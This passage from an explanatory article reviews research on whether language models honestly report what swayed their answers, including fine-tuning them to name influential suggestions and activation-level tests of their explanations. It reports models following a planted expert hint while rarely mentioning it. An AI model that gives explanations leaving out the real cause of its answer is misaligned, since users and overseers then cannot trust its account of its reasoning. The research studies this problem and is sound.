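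The cutoffs also make some of the labels unreliable. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time anyway, there is a 31 percent chance that four runs will result in the suggestion being labeled influential, and the same chance that it will be labeled not influential. No explanation could consistently match such labels. But unreliable labels can't account for most of the omissions, because models that detected an influence should still have mentioned it far more often than 1 or 10 percent of the time.

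### Training models to report influence

Zhou and colleagues used the same removal test to create training data. They took a model's own replies and rewrote only the last line, naming the suggestion if removing it changed the answer and writing "none" if it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected replies. All four open models they trained this way were more accurate than any of the leading models, which had no such training.

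Part of the improvement could come from simply naming the user's suggestion as an influence whenever the answer matches it. This rule works fairly well because a model rarely gives a wrong answer that matches the suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it. The researchers therefore also looked at only the answers that matched the suggestion, where the rule is no better than guessing. Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.52 to 0.74 on these answers.

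Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not have the same effect. On a smaller set of questions, a version of Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 0.74 when the researchers checked its reasoning but 0.50 when they checked its final reply, the part a user reads.

The skill also didn't transfer to every kind of information. A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of web search results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this and helped with some new kinds, but it barely helped Qwen3-8B with notes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's message. All four kinds stated or argued for a particular answer, unlike a fact such as a person's income. A tester would therefore have to check separately whether a model trained this way reports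 the effect of such a fact.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish a fact's influence on the answer from the model's internal reliance on that fact. Suppose a couple with an income of $57,000 asks whether they qualify for the credit, and the model says no. If it also says no when the prompt leaves out the income, then the income had no influence by the removal test. Yet the model may have compared $57,000 with the limit in the first case and made a general guess in the second. An interchange intervention could reveal the comparison that the removal test misses.

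They also don't claim that the trained models observe their own workings. A model might learn that people's suggestions tend to sway it on obscure questions, then name the suggestion as an influence whenever a question looks obscure. Its report would often be right, but the model would be predicting its own behavior from the question, much as an outside observer could.

### Does the explanation draw on the original cause?

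Eftekharizadeh's September 2026 paper examines what happens inside a model when it explains an answer it has already given. The model might use the information that led to the answer, or it might generate a plausible reason from the answer.

The experiment added the sentence about an expert's choice to 2,116 multiple-choice questions. In the three main models, which have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the share of answers matching the expert's wrong choice by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen that option, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 percent of their explanations. But a model can use a fact without mentioning it, so these omissions don't show whether the expert's choice influenced the explanation.

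Eftekharizadeh made minimal pairs in which the expert named one wrong option or another, while the answer that the model had to explain stayed the same. One test copied activity from the stage where the model answered into the stage where it explained. This shifted the probabilities of the next word in the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a prompt where the expert had named the other option shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activity from elsewhere, regardless of which option the expert had named, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation uses the expert's choice.

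Like the paraphrase baseline in a behavioral test, this control measures how much the output changes after interference that doesn't carry the target fact, so the tester can subtract that amount.

Another test removed the direction in the activations that encoded the expert's choice. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, but even there it was only 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the choice in the prompt. It was clearly larger than the effect of removing a random direction with similar statistical properties, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. But Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels that said which option the expert had named and fitted a new direction in the same way. Removing that direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect.

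A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, did pass the main criterion on one test, which replaced the direction's value instead of removing it. But the replacement changed the model's activity about three times as much as one control did and about twelve times as much as the other, so the size of the change could explain the result. The pairs also changed two things at once, which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining.

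Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments leave open whether the models use the expert's choice when they explain their answers, because the models could be doing so through a route the tests missed. All four models are small, and the Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off, so larger models that reason before answering could behave differently.
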